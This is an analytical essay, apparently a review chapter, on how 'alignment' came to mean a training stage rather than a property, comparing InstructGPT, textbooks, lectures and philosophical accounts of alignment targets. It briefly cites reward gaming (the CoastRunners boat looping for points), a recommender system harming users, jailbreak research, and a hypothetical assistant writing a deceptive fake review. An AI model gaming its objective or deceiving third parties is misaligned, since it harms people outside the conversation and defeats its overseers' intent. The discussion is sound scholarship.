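The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They were paid to follow instructions the researchers had written, and to save money the researchers usually had only one labeller judge each comparison. The researchers also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, which put their own preferences, and indirectly OpenAI's, into the data. Customers influenced the result too, because their prompts determined which requests the model was trained on. A customer might want something its own users do not, such as a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible.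 For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people those employees knew.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" claimed only that its technique can align a model with a "specific human reference group for a specific application". Its authors wrote that nobody could train one system to match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but acknowledged that this would still leave hard decisions about which groups to include and how people could opt out. They chose the user's inferred intention "for simplicity" from the possible targets that the philosopher Iason Gabriel had distinguished.

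Leike and colleagues had set aside the question of whose preferences to use by considering a single user. Ouyang and colleagues could not avoid it, since real comparisons have to come from someone. Their caveat is easy to lose when a model is called "aligned" without saying that it was aligned with the preferences of about 40 contractors following OpenAI's instructions. Readers may assume the word means aligned with human values, as it often had over the preceding eight years.

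### From "alignment procedure" to "alignment"

Ouyang and colleagues generally describe their training with the verb "aligning" or add a second noun to "alignment", as in "alignment procedure", "alignment technique" and "alignment process". An alignment procedure is meant to produce alignment, just as a weight-loss programme is meant to produce weight loss, and either can fail. Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment" alone for the property of being aligned, for instance when they report that InstructGPT models "retain some alignment" on tasks that were rare in their training.

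The remaining step was to shorten "after the alignment procedure" to "after alignment". Nouns ending in "-ment" often name both an action and its result, as "measurement" does. "Wheel alignment", for example, can mean the work a mechanic does or the resulting position of the wheels. The double meaning does no harm there, because people agree on what straight means and the mechanic has a gauge to check it, but there is no such gauge for language models. If "alignment" means the work, then every model that has had the work done is an "aligned model", however it behaves.

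In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues distinguished alignment work by its purpose. Many companies fine-tune models on data from people before putting them into products, but they did not count this as alignment work, because those companies want a model that does well at one particular job and are not trying to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. By that test, two companies could run the same algorithm on similar data and only one would be doing alignment, though both would be once the word named the algorithm or the training stage.

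OpenAI's next releases brought the training to a far larger audience. In the launch post for ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI called the model a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, which it called RLHF. In the abstract of its GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, OpenAI credited a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better at adhering to desired behaviour. "Alignment" still modifies "process" in that phrase, but it now identifies a stage that follows pretraining, and OpenAI used other words for what the stage achieved.

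### Whether the meaning changed

The strongest case that the meaning changed comes from comparing 2014 with 2022. In 2014 MIRI reserved "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system with beneficial goals, and would not have accepted apparent success as proof. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the word, with qualifications, to a model that hedged when asked what a cannonball does to a pumpkin, and their evidence was ratings and test scores. The target of alignment had changed from human interests to customers' inferred wishes. Most importantly, "alignment" had become a label for a training stage. Developers can look up whether a model has been through that stage, but they would still have to find out whether it is aligned in MIRI's sense, and it may not be.

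The steps in between weaken much of this argument. MIRI's researchers had used the phrase about programmers' intentions in 2014, before they settled on human interests, and Russell had expected the problem to arise in unimpressive machines. Shapiro and Schachter had written about ordinary users and limited software. The definition in the InstructGPT paper is the one from 2018, almost word for word. Ouyang and colleagues did not think they had changed the subject. They described their work as part of a programme to align AI systems with human intentions, and pointed out that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block. They also acknowledged that their approach does not address the problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. "Alignment" already had several competing definitions, so it had no single meaning to lose.

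The older sense is also still in use. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of lecture slides from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, defines the subject as the design problem of getting AI agents to "do what we really want them to do". The slides also raise the question of what happens when this conflicts with the interests of other people, or with morality. This definition describes a problem and does not imply that a particular training step can solve it.

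The use of "alignment" to name a training step is easy to confuse with a change in what "aligned" requires of a system, which shifted from good goals towards the user's intentions. People have disagreed about that requirement for nearly as long as the term has existed, and still do. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes "aimability" for making an AI do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment concerns aimability.

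Both of those words still describe something that a developer might fail to achieve. The new use of "alignment" named a stage of training, whether or not the training succeeded. This is better described as an additional meaning than a replacement, since the same paper, and sometimes the same paragraph, can contain both. Ouyang and colleagues could write about an alignment procedure that left their models only partly aligned, and expect readers to follow. Readers who first met the word as the name of a training stage had less reason to notice the two meanings in that sentence.

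## How textbooks, courses and model reports use the two terms

Textbooks and lecture slides from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same training steps but apply "alignment" to different parts of them. Some count instruction tuning as alignment, some start alignment after instruction tuning, and at least one textbook ties the word to safety. Mellum 2, which went through SFT and RLVR but had no preference training, is therefore aligned in the first sense but not the second. It is aligned in the third sense only if its training taught it to avoid harm.

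### Alignment that includes instruction tuning

Jurafsky and Martin state the first use in the January 2025 draft of their textbook: "Together we refer to instruction tuning and preference alignment as model alignment." "Preference alignment" is their name for preference training. Their reason resembles the argument for calling InstructGPT's training "alignment". They describe next-word prediction as "misaligned with the human need for models to be helpful and non-harmful", and both kinds of training are meant to correct that.

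In the August 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin define a base model as one that "hasn't yet been aligned either by instruction tuning or preference alignment". Here "aligned" describes how developers have trained a model, regardless of how it behaves. By this definition, FLAN was an aligned model, although the FLAN paper never uses the word. The definition gives an odd result for Olmo 3's RL-Zero variant, which goes straight from pretraining to RLVR. Because RL-Zero has had neither instruction tuning nor preference training, it would still be a base model after reinforcement learning.

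Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, make the same division. Their chapter "Alignment" has a section on "instruction alignment", which begins with SFT, followed by sections on "human preference alignment", which cover RLHF and DPO. They recommend preference training as an additional step because SFT uses explicit pairs of instructions and responses, and it is hard to put tone, style or subjective quality into such pairs. They add that a model trained on these pairs generalises only as well as their variety and quality allow.

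Even Xiao and Zhu do not always follow this use. In their preface they describe foundation models that "are then fine-tuned, aligned, and prompted", as though fine-tuning and aligning were separate tasks.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) bases the wide sense of "alignment" on a definition instead of a list of steps. It traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. It then adopts Christiano's definition and treats training as a way to shrink an "alignment gap" between what a model does and what a person intends. The two ways to shrink the gap are learning a reward function that captures what people want, as RLHF does, and imitating people.

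A short calculation connects imitation to SFT. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a person whose behaviour the model should copy gives response y to prompt x, and let p(y | x) be the model's probability. The KL divergence between them is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x) − Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

where both sums run over all possible responses. Training changes only p, so it cannot affect the first sum. Making the divergence small therefore means making −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) small. This quantity is the cross-entropy, and SFT estimates it from the responses people actually wrote. So SFT and RLHF can both count as alignment, one by copying behaviour and the other by learning what to reward. The weak point is the step from the definition to the formula. Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, while the divergence compares only what it outputs.

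Some authors go further and describe alignment as if it were only instruction tuning. *Entropy Law* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, first defines alignment as including both SFT and RLHF, but states in the next sentence that alignment "is performed using instruction datasets" made of instructions paired with outputs. This describes SFT but omits the comparisons between responses that RLHF needs.

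The name "superficial alignment hypothesis" reflects a similar use of "alignment". Xiao and Zhu explain that, under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and the later phase adds little. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully prepared examples. The resulting model was competitive with or better than models that had gone through much more fine-tuning. The experiment used SFT, so someone who reserves "alignment" for preference training would find the hypothesis misnamed.

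### Alignment that follows instruction tuning

A course at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte uses "alignment" in the narrower sense. Bunescu's *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent* includes a diagram headed "Training LLMs: Pretraining, Instruction Tuning, Alignment". In the diagram's three stages, pretraining produces a "Pretrained Model", instruction fine-tuning produces an "Instruct Model", and human preference alignment produces an "Aligned Model".

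Bunescu illustrates the difference with the moon prompt. His example for instruction fine-tuning gives the model a single answer to copy, beginning "Some people went". For the next stage, he pairs that answer with one beginning "In 1969, Apollo 11", so the model can learn by comparing the two. In this scheme, a model trained only on the first kind of example follows instructions but is not yet aligned.

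The title of the slides, however, presents alignment with user intent as the purpose of all post-training, including the SFT stage. Bunescu also sets Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 chapter as supplementary reading. The chapter says that instruction tuning already makes a model aligned, which contradicts a diagram that students will have seen before reading it.

Both uses of "alignment" could have come from the textbook. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 title lists "Instruction Tuning" and "Alignment" side by side, although their definition of alignment includes instruction tuning. Their section on RLHF and DPO is headed "LLM Alignment via Preference-Based Learning", and one of its figures shows an "Instruction-Tuned LLM" becoming a "Preference-Aligned Model". The two uses are compatible as long as the word "preference" is kept, because a model already aligned by instruction tuning can then become preference-aligned.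 Shortening "preference-aligned" to "aligned" implies that the model was not aligned before this step.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) is harder to classify. It sets out to find where reinforcement learning "aimed at producing alignment" changes a language model. The paper uses 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses to compare Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which it describes as the product of supervised fine-tuning. If that description is correct, the comparison could reveal effects of alignment in the wide sense but could not isolate the effects of reinforcement learning, because neither model would have undergone it.

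The word "Instruct" in a product name does not indicate which training steps a model received. Olmo 3's Instruct model received SFT, DPO and RLVR, so it would belong under "Aligned Model" in Bunescu's diagram.

### Alignment as safety work

Jurafsky and Martin describe a third use of "alignment" in a new introductory chapter of their August 2026 draft, where they write that "the attempt to develop methods to address safety issues is often called alignment". They define its goal as a model that does no harm and behaves in ways that "align with human needs and values". They also call alignment "a very underspecified concept", because people's needs and values differ and can conflict.

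This definition selects training by its purpose, so it covers some but not all of the training in each step. The draft mentions that preference alignment can improve any aspect of a model, including its dessert recipes, but training for better recipes would hardly be alignment in the safety sense. The draft also includes an instruction-tuning example in which someone asks how to obtain another person's social security number and the response is a refusal. Training on that example is alignment in the safety sense, though it involves only SFT.

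The safety sense also covers work other than training. Among the ways to reduce harm, Jurafsky and Martin list testing a product's psychological effects on its users, having a security team attack its own system, and putting written principles into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. But in the same passage they recommend including examples about harm "in the alignment training". The phrase apparently means instruction tuning and preference training here, since there would be little need to recommend adding safety examples to safety training.

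This is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that "alignment" is used to mean only safety training. The authors report that people often use the word for safety work, but they give no count, and the course slides by Bunescu and others do not define it that way. In *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a lecture at Linköping University in Sweden, Heintz (2026) treats safety as one of two aims of preference training, which is used "to push general answer quality and safety". Heintz also motivates instruction fine-tuning by saying that language models are "not aligned with user intent". The problem there is that a base model continues the text of a request instead of carrying it out, which makes it unhelpful more than dangerous.

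### What "instruction tuning" covers

The scope of "instruction tuning" also varies, though less than that of "alignment". Jurafsky and Martin use the term for SFT on almost any requests and responses. Their examples include FLAN-style data, refusals of harmful requests, and part of Aya, a multilingual collection for which 3,000 volunteers wrote 204,000 instructions and responses in 65 languages.

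*Post-training*, a Boston University lecture by Mueller and Gao (2026), defines instruction tuning as supervising a language model on "data derived from many NLP tasks", which is close to FLAN's narrow sense. Taken literally, this definition excludes a contractor's answer to the moon prompt, because the answer wasn't derived from an NLP task.

The table below applies these definitions to five kinds of training. "Task SFT" means SFT on converted NLP datasets, and "chat SFT" means SFT on assistant-style requests and responses.

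| Training step | Instruction tuning | Alignment that includes instruction tuning | Alignment that follows instruction tuning | Alignment as safety work | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task SFT | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chat SFT | Yes for Jurafsky and Martin, doubtful for Mueller and Gao | Yes | No | Only examples about avoiding harm | Yes |
| Preference training | No | Yes | Yes | Only when the aim is to avoid harm | Yes |
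| Safety training | Only if by SFT | Yes, if by SFT or preference training | Only if by preference training | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | No | Unclear | Unclear | No, unless the check concerns harm | Yes |

The answer for safety training is conditional in most columns because the name does not specify a method. A developer who teaches refusals by SFT has done instruction tuning, and so has not yet begun alignment in Bunescu's sense, even if the model already refuses every dangerous request. Only the last column has the same answer in every row.

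### One textbook through its drafts

Jurafsky and Martin publish their textbook online and revise it often. The authors and subject stay the same, so differences between drafts are better evidence of a change in terminology than differences between two professors' slides.

| Draft | Title of the chapter | What a base model is |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning | A pretrained model not yet aligned by instruction tuning or RLHF |
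| August 2025 | Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute | A pretrained model not yet aligned by instruction tuning or preference alignment |
| August 2026 | Post-training | The result of pretraining |

Jurafsky and Martin already used "post-training" in the oldest of these drafts, for the steps they also called model alignment. One section was headed "Post-training and Model Alignment", and the next, on SFT, was headed "Model Alignment: Instruction Tuning". By August 2025 the chapter title began with "Post-training", the SFT section was just "Instruction Tuning", and the main heading containing "alignment" was for preference training. The headings had moved towards the narrower use of "alignment", but the formal definition of model alignment still included both SFT and preference training.

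In an undated draft, probably from January 2026, *Post-training* is chapter 10. It keeps the long title of August 2025 and the same definitions of model alignment and a base model.

The August 2026 contents page lists the chapter as just "Post-training". In the introductory chapter of that release, Jurafsky and Martin describe post-training as including instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their new description of a base model no longer depends on the word "aligned". Under it, Olmo 3's RL-Zero stops being a base model as soon as reinforcement learning begins.

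Jurafsky and Martin also changed how they relate alignment to safety. In January 2025, they wrote of "adding safety training into instruction tuning" and called preference alignment an important aspect of safety training. Safety was one purpose of alignment, along with getting a model to follow instructions. In August 2026, they introduced alignment as a name for the effort to make models safe, and the section on it is called "Safety and Alignment".

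Jurafsky and Martin do not explain these changes, but they probably renamed the chapter because it had more to cover. In August 2025 they counted three levels of training, which were pretraining, instruction tuning and preference alignment. A year later they counted four stages, adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Model alignment" was a reasonable name for two methods meant to make models helpful and harmless, but it fits training on mathematics problems less well.

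### Whether reasoning training counts as alignment

In the 2026 draft, Jurafsky and Martin call the fourth stage "RL for reasoning" or "RL with verifiable rewards", and illustrate it with problems such as how many slices there are in two large pizzas and two small ones. In their diagram of the four stages, however, they label the resulting model "Final Aligned LLM".

The label could mean that reasoning training is the last part of alignment, or that the model was already aligned and is now finished. The rest of the chapter favours the second reading, since it defines alignment by human needs and values, and the reasoning stage by tasks with clear right answers. A student could still understandably take the diagram to mean the first.

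Xiao and Zhu's book covers SFT and preference training in its chapter on alignment, and reasoning in a separate chapter with its own sections on how to train for it. Mueller and Gao separate alignment from reasoning training less clearly. They write that post-training "aligns a trained model to be more helpful or better at following instructions", and they list RLVR with RLHF and DPO as common post-training methods. Together, these statements imply that RLVR aligns models, although they do not say so directly.

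The question is harder when the program checks whether a response obeys a formal constraint, such as containing a certain keyword or more than 30 sentences, instead of checking for a correct answer. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a prompt that asks whether the government made up the moon landing as propaganda and requires the response to include the exact phrase "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". They point out that the program does not judge whether the response is correct. A model that endorsed the conspiracy theory would get the same reward as one that rejected it, provided each used a permitted phrase.

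This might still be partial alignment under the definition Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, which concerns what the user intends, since the user did ask for one of those phrases. It isn't alignment under the safety definition, because the check doesn't test whether the response misleads anyone. It also isn't instruction tuning in the usual sense, since the method is reinforcement learning, but it has the same purpose instruction tuning had from the start, which is to make a model follow instructions.

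So reasoning training sometimes appears under a heading or label that includes "alignment", but none of these textbooks and courses explicitly includes it in its definition of alignment. The way Xiao and Zhu organize their material is evidence against including it.

### How model reports name the steps

Developers have a more practical reason to name each step in their reports, since readers may want to repeat it. Olmo 3's developers label their stages SFT, DPO and RLVR, and Mellum 2's report describes SFT and RLVR. These names refer to methods rather than results, so readers don't have to agree on what an aligned model is to check whether developers used DPO.

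Chang and colleagues call their whole eight-stage recipe for Rufus-Air "post-training" in the title "An Open LLM Post-Training Recipe". Only the last stage is RLHF, so "alignment" in Bunescu's sense would cover just that one. In a wide sense, "alignment" would have to cover three stages of practice with tools, for which it seems a strange name. The term "post-training" avoids having to choose between these two senses.

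Developers who drop "alignment" from a phrase like OpenAI's "post-training alignment process" leave out the purpose of the training and avoid implying that they achieved it.

### "Post-training" as the umbrella term

Recent teaching materials often use "post-training" as the name for the whole process. Park opens a Georgia Tech lecture by asking what happened between 2020 and 2022, and answers "Post-training!" He then covers SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLVR under that heading. In 2022, OpenAI had presented the same development as "aligning language models". *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) covers SFT in one chapter, as a part of post-training.

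Nathan Lambert's textbook shows a similar shift to "post-training", though from the name of a method, RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) has the subtitle "A short introduction to RLHF and post-training focused on language models". When Lambert announced the printed edition in his newsletter, Interconnects, he called it a "post-training textbook" and acknowledged that the book's title was a little out of date (*5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*). The summary of training stages in *Lecture 1*, the overview from the book's accompanying course, describes each stage by its effect and does not call any of them alignment. Instruction tuning teaches a question-and-answer format, preference tuning makes the model "richer and more flexible", and RLVR improves its performance on questions with checkable answers.

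"Post-training" has an advantage over "alignment" as a general name because it refers only to when the training happens. Authors can use it for training on mathematics problems without deciding whose values the problems reflect, and for training that fails. But they do not always agree on what it covers either. In August 2025 Jurafsky and Martin included test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while producing an answer, as "another aspect of post-training". Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead a model to write out its reasoning without any change to its parameters. A year later they discussed this under inference, the use of a finished model. Heintz lists pretraining as the first item on a slide headed "Post-Training", presumably to show where the sequence begins.

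"Alignment" is still used as the general term. Xiao and Zhu still had a chapter called "Alignment" in October 2026, in which they mention that SFT can be regarded as a post-training step. Heintz uses "alignment" in the title of the lecture and "post-training" on a slide. Mueller and Gao call their lecture "Post-training" but use the verb "aligns" to explain what post-training does. "Post-training" seems to be replacing "alignment" as the heading for the whole sequence, while "alignment" remains in use for the purpose of that sequence and for the preference stage.

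### What these examples can show about frequency

A few textbooks, lectures and reports are enough to show that each use exists and that one author can adopt two of them in the same chapter, but not which use is most common. A search for material on "post-training" tends to find documents with that word in their titles, and a search for "alignment" would have found different ones.

The examples are also not independent. Bunescu assigns Jurafsky and Martin's textbook as reading and defines instruction tuning in nearly the same words, including their remark that the tasks range from machine translation to meal planning. Heintz credits slides by three other people, one at Linköping and two at American universities. Counting each lecture separately could count one influential chapter several times, and a change in that chapter might look like a change across the field.

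The apparent rise of "post-training" is especially uncertain for this reason. Jurafsky and Martin's drafts show that two authors changed their terminology within 20 months. To show a wider change, someone would have to choose the search terms in advance, sample papers and model reports from each year, and classify every use by the training steps it covers. The sample would need to include reports from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose widely used models may influence other researchers' vocabulary more than any textbook.

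## Literature reviews and philosophical arguments about what alignment covers

The nearest thing to a systematic count of what authors mean by "alignment" is *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), which covers one research community. Dönmez and Falenska searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, for work published between 2022 and early August 2025. They studied how researchers decide what counts as socially desirable behaviour in an AI system, a subject they call "sociotechnical alignment", and did not ask which training steps authors call "alignment".

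### What two literature reviews counted

Dönmez and Falenska started with 37,260 papers, of which 34,135 had an abstract in English. A program kept the 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords, including "alignment", "value", "feedback" and "preferences". The researchers grouped these by vocabulary and dropped the groups that were mostly about other topics, such as machine translation, which left 790. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts and judged 497 to be about alignment. Removing the 206 that dealt only with technical questions and ten others that involved images or other media left a final sample of 281 papers.

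The three students all studied computational linguistics, so they weren't new to the vocabulary, but they found it hard at first to agree on which papers were about alignment. In a trial on 50 papers, their agreement averaged 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed the disputed cases, it rose to 0.80 on another 50 papers.

They also labelled each paper by its alignment target, using several labels where necessary. The most frequent label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers whose abstracts did not clearly state a target. Safety was the most common named target, with 62 papers, compared with 33 for culture and only 15 for "value". Abstracts have little room for definitions, so some of the 69 papers may state their targets more clearly in the main text. But when Dönmez and Falenska read the papers about values closely, they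 found that the word referred to things as different as ranked lists of rules, stakeholders' priorities and directions in a model's internal activations.

None of this shows how often researchers in general use "alignment" for safety, because the reviewers chose papers for their social content, which includes safety. Before making that choice, they grouped the 1,089 papers by vocabulary. The largest coherent group was 211 papers on preference optimization, RLHF and reward models, compared with 53 on safety and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions) and 58 on instruction tuning and related data. Safety accounts for 22% of the final 281 papers. If none of the 206 excluded technical papers concerned safety, adding them back would reduce its share to about 13%.

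The keywords also made it easier for a paper on RLHF to qualify than one on instruction tuning, because the list included "feedback", "reinforcement" and "preferences" but not "instruction". A form of "align" occurs in 3,344 abstracts in the archive, about three times the number of papers the program kept. The students' labels describe goals, so a paper labelled "safety" might use SFT, RLHF or no training at all. Even a representative sample with these labels would not show which steps authors call alignment.

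*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about a different literature. It reviews 172 computer-science papers from before December 2023 and finds their definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Some papers had no definition, even though the reviewers had screened for papers that tried to define the term, so such papers are probably more common in the wider literature. The sample, like the other one, came from a search by topic, and one person did all the coding.

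### Turning a vague word into data

Building a dataset makes it harder for researchers to leave "alignment" undefined, because someone has to decide what to ask the labellers. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares the word to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed referent that different groups fill with their own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but the people who support it can want quite different things. Laclau thought such terms also serve power, because a group that supplies the meaning can present its own aims as everyone's.

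Kirk and colleagues propose that anyone building an alignment dataset should answer two questions. The first is whether its dimensions are broad, such as which output is better, or specific, such as which output is more honest. The second is whether the developer defines the terms for labellers (prescriptive) or lets them use their own understanding (descriptive).

Whether a dataset's aims are broad or specific is independent of whether they are prescriptive or descriptive, and existing datasets cover all four combinations. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers which summary was best, which is broad, but prescribed what a good summary does, such as serving the same purpose as the original post. Zheng and colleagues asked internet users which of two chatbot answers was better without defining "better", so their data are broad and descriptive. Thoppilan and colleagues at Google were specific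 and prescriptive. They named quality, safety and informativeness as aims, and defined safety by objectives derived from the company's AI Principles. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness but mostly let crowdworkers interpret these as they saw fit, so their data are specific and descriptive.

The choice of definitions determines how to interpret disagreement between labellers. Suppose six out of ten labellers call a joke harmless and four call it harmful. Under prescriptive rules, somebody has misread the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer might reasonably take a majority vote. Under descriptive rules, the split is a finding about how people see the joke, which a majority vote would discard. Researchers do not always keep to one view. Kirk and colleagues point to a paper in which Ziegler and colleagues call the judging of summaries subjective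 and, on the same page, discuss averaging out the "noise".

A dataset that leaves its definitions open can still reflect the views of a small and unrepresentative group of labellers. Kirk and colleagues worry most about cases where nobody discloses this, because the views of a few crowdworkers in the United States can then be mistaken for universal ones. One group of researchers they cite asked raters directly whether a text was aligned with a human value such as morality, which left the raters to define all the terms themselves.

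These questions also apply to instruction tuning. Kirk and colleagues intend their framework for demonstrations as much as for comparisons, and when a developer asks a contractor to write a "helpful" answer, the contractor has to draw on some idea of what "helpful" means.

"Empty" is probably too strong a word for "alignment", because Kirk and colleagues themselves expect people to agree about extreme cases and disagree at the margins. Few people would call a model that tried to poison its users aligned. Kirk and colleagues also decline to rank the four combinations, and ask only that developers report which one they chose.

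### Six possible targets

Kirk and colleagues' framework can describe how developers collect judgements, but it doesn't specify what an AI system should ultimately match. For that question, many authors rely on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six possible targets: instructions, intentions, the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, interests, and values. Ouyang and colleagues used Gabriel's distinctions when they chose a target for InstructGPT.

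A café owner might type "Write a five-star review of my café" into an assistant, planning to post the result under an invented name. FLAN's templates included requests to write a film review, so writing a review is an ordinary task for instruction tuning.

| Target | In Gabriel's account, the agent does | What would satisfy it here |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person instructs | Any five-star review, even one that begins "I own this café" |
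| Expressed intentions | What the person intends | A review that sounds like a real customer |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers | An extravagant review, if she has always picked the most flattering draft |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Another way to attract customers, if she would drop the plan on learning that the website penalizes fake reviews |
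| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Whatever keeps the business healthy, perhaps blunt advice about the coffee |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Help that deceives nobody, such as a card inviting customers to leave reviews |

An assistant that writes a convincing fake review has followed the instruction and satisfies the first two targets. It fails the last, at least by the standards of most societies, because the review misleads people who are choosing where to eat and takes business from honest competitors. The judgment also depends on the circumstances. If the owner were teaching a class on spotting fake reviews and wanted an example, the same text could satisfy all six targets.

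Gabriel argues that none of the first five is a complete answer. An AI can follow instructions too literally. He mentions an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. He considers intentions a better target, and thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between what people say and what they mean. But people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or unethical.

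Revealed preferences raise a technical problem because many sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. They are also missing for situations that people seldom face, such as emergencies. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little, and then a system that gives them what they seem to want perpetuates the unfairness. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors but not malice, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone, and the owner might want the fake review even more if she learned that nobody would detect it.

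A person's interests cover much of what matters to her but do not settle what she is entitled to, since stealing may be in her interest. Gabriel therefore favours values as the target, by which he means in practice principles based on people's beliefs about value. This target also has difficulties, because someone has to choose the principles, and the owner may see nothing wrong with fake reviews. Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles among people who disagree, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and program it in.

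His proposal allows an assistant to follow instructions. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant built on that principle would do what its owner asked in nearly all cases but would refuse the request for the fake review.

### Whether following the user's intent is the core of alignment

According to one argument, alignment means that a system does what its user intends, and users express their intentions mainly by giving instructions. Training a model to follow instructions would therefore be the main part of aligning it, and anything else would be an addition.

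The definitions by Christiano and by Leike and colleagues give the first premise respectable support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a practical reason for a similar definition. A common account of alignment mentions an AI's goals and values, but scientists do not know whether current systems have coherent ones, so much safety research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

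The second premise is weaker, because an instruction is only evidence of an intention. A model that learned to satisfy the literal words would write "I own this café" and fail the owner. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody wants literal obedience and that "instruction following" has always meant reading requests sensibly, but this changes what the training has to teach. Gabriel suggests that a system may need to know a great deal about people's culture, preferences and values to understand what they mean, and none of that is in the instruction.

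The argument also depends on whose intentions count. In the common account that *The Singapore Consensus* cites, the intentions are those of an AI's "human creators or operators". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe InstructGPT's kind of alignment as matching the wishes of users "or indeed developers". Users and developers can want opposite things. If a developer has trained its assistant to refuse to write fake reviews and a user asks for one, refusing follows the developer's intention and writing the review follows the user's. If developers' intentions count, safety training is as central to alignment as instruction following. Instruction following stays at the centre if only users' intentions count, but then every refusal the user did not want is a small failure of alignment.

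Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the person expected or an outcome she would have endorsed. Unless people choose one of these meanings beforehand, they can describe almost any bad result as unintended. Suppose the website catches the café owner and removes her listing. She did not intend that, yet the assistant wrote the review she wanted. Großmann recommends judging a system against a target set in advance, as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

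The argument is still right that an assistant has to understand requests, whatever its target. It must work out what the owner wants even to refuse the fake review for the right reason or to suggest something better. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes a similar concession from the other side of the debate, treating alignment with instructions and intentions as a possible "stepping stone" towards alignment with values. But understanding a request is different from obeying it, and only understanding is necessary for every target.

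### Whether it could ever be enough

The opposing argument is that a definition that refers only to the user's intent leaves out people outside the conversation, such as readers of the fake review, who gave no instructions. The philosophical literature makes this point repeatedly. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* notes that research has tended to consider a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also take account of other people's preferences, goals and well-being. Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished but makes its users more polarized or addicted. Whether that system counts as aligned depends on whether the definition covers harm to users.

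A defender of the narrow definition can accept all of this but deny that it concerns alignment. On this view, the assistant that writes the fake review is aligned, and its owner has misused it. Großmann's point about hindsight gives this reply some support, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The reply is consistent, but anyone who adopts it can no longer offer "our model is aligned" as a reason to think that the model is safe for other people.

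Another reply is that if people cannot agree on what is right, it is unclear why a developer's view should override the user's. Obedience at least leaves the decision with an identifiable person who may have to answer for it. Jha and colleagues mention a related worry, that letting AI systems and their developers override users could concentrate power. Gabriel's answer is that principles should come from a fair process, so that no group simply imposes its own. Großmann finds this more plausible than the search for one correct set of values, but thinks it replaces the question of which values are right with the question of which process is fair.

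The point about third parties is stronger than the point about contested values. It does not require agreement on every moral question, since people with very different values object to fraud. Contested values are a difficulty for every target except perhaps literal instructions, and even then someone has to decide whether literal obedience is acceptable. So following instructions is not enough to make a system "aligned" if the word is meant to give people other than the user any idea of how the system will treat them.

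That conclusion concerns a goal rather than a method. An instruction-tuning example could pair the café owner's request with a polite refusal and an offer to write the card instead. Developers can therefore use instruction tuning to teach a model when not to follow instructions. Researchers would need experiments, rather than the philosophical argument, to determine whether SFT teaches this as reliably as other methods do.

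### Objections to preferences as the target

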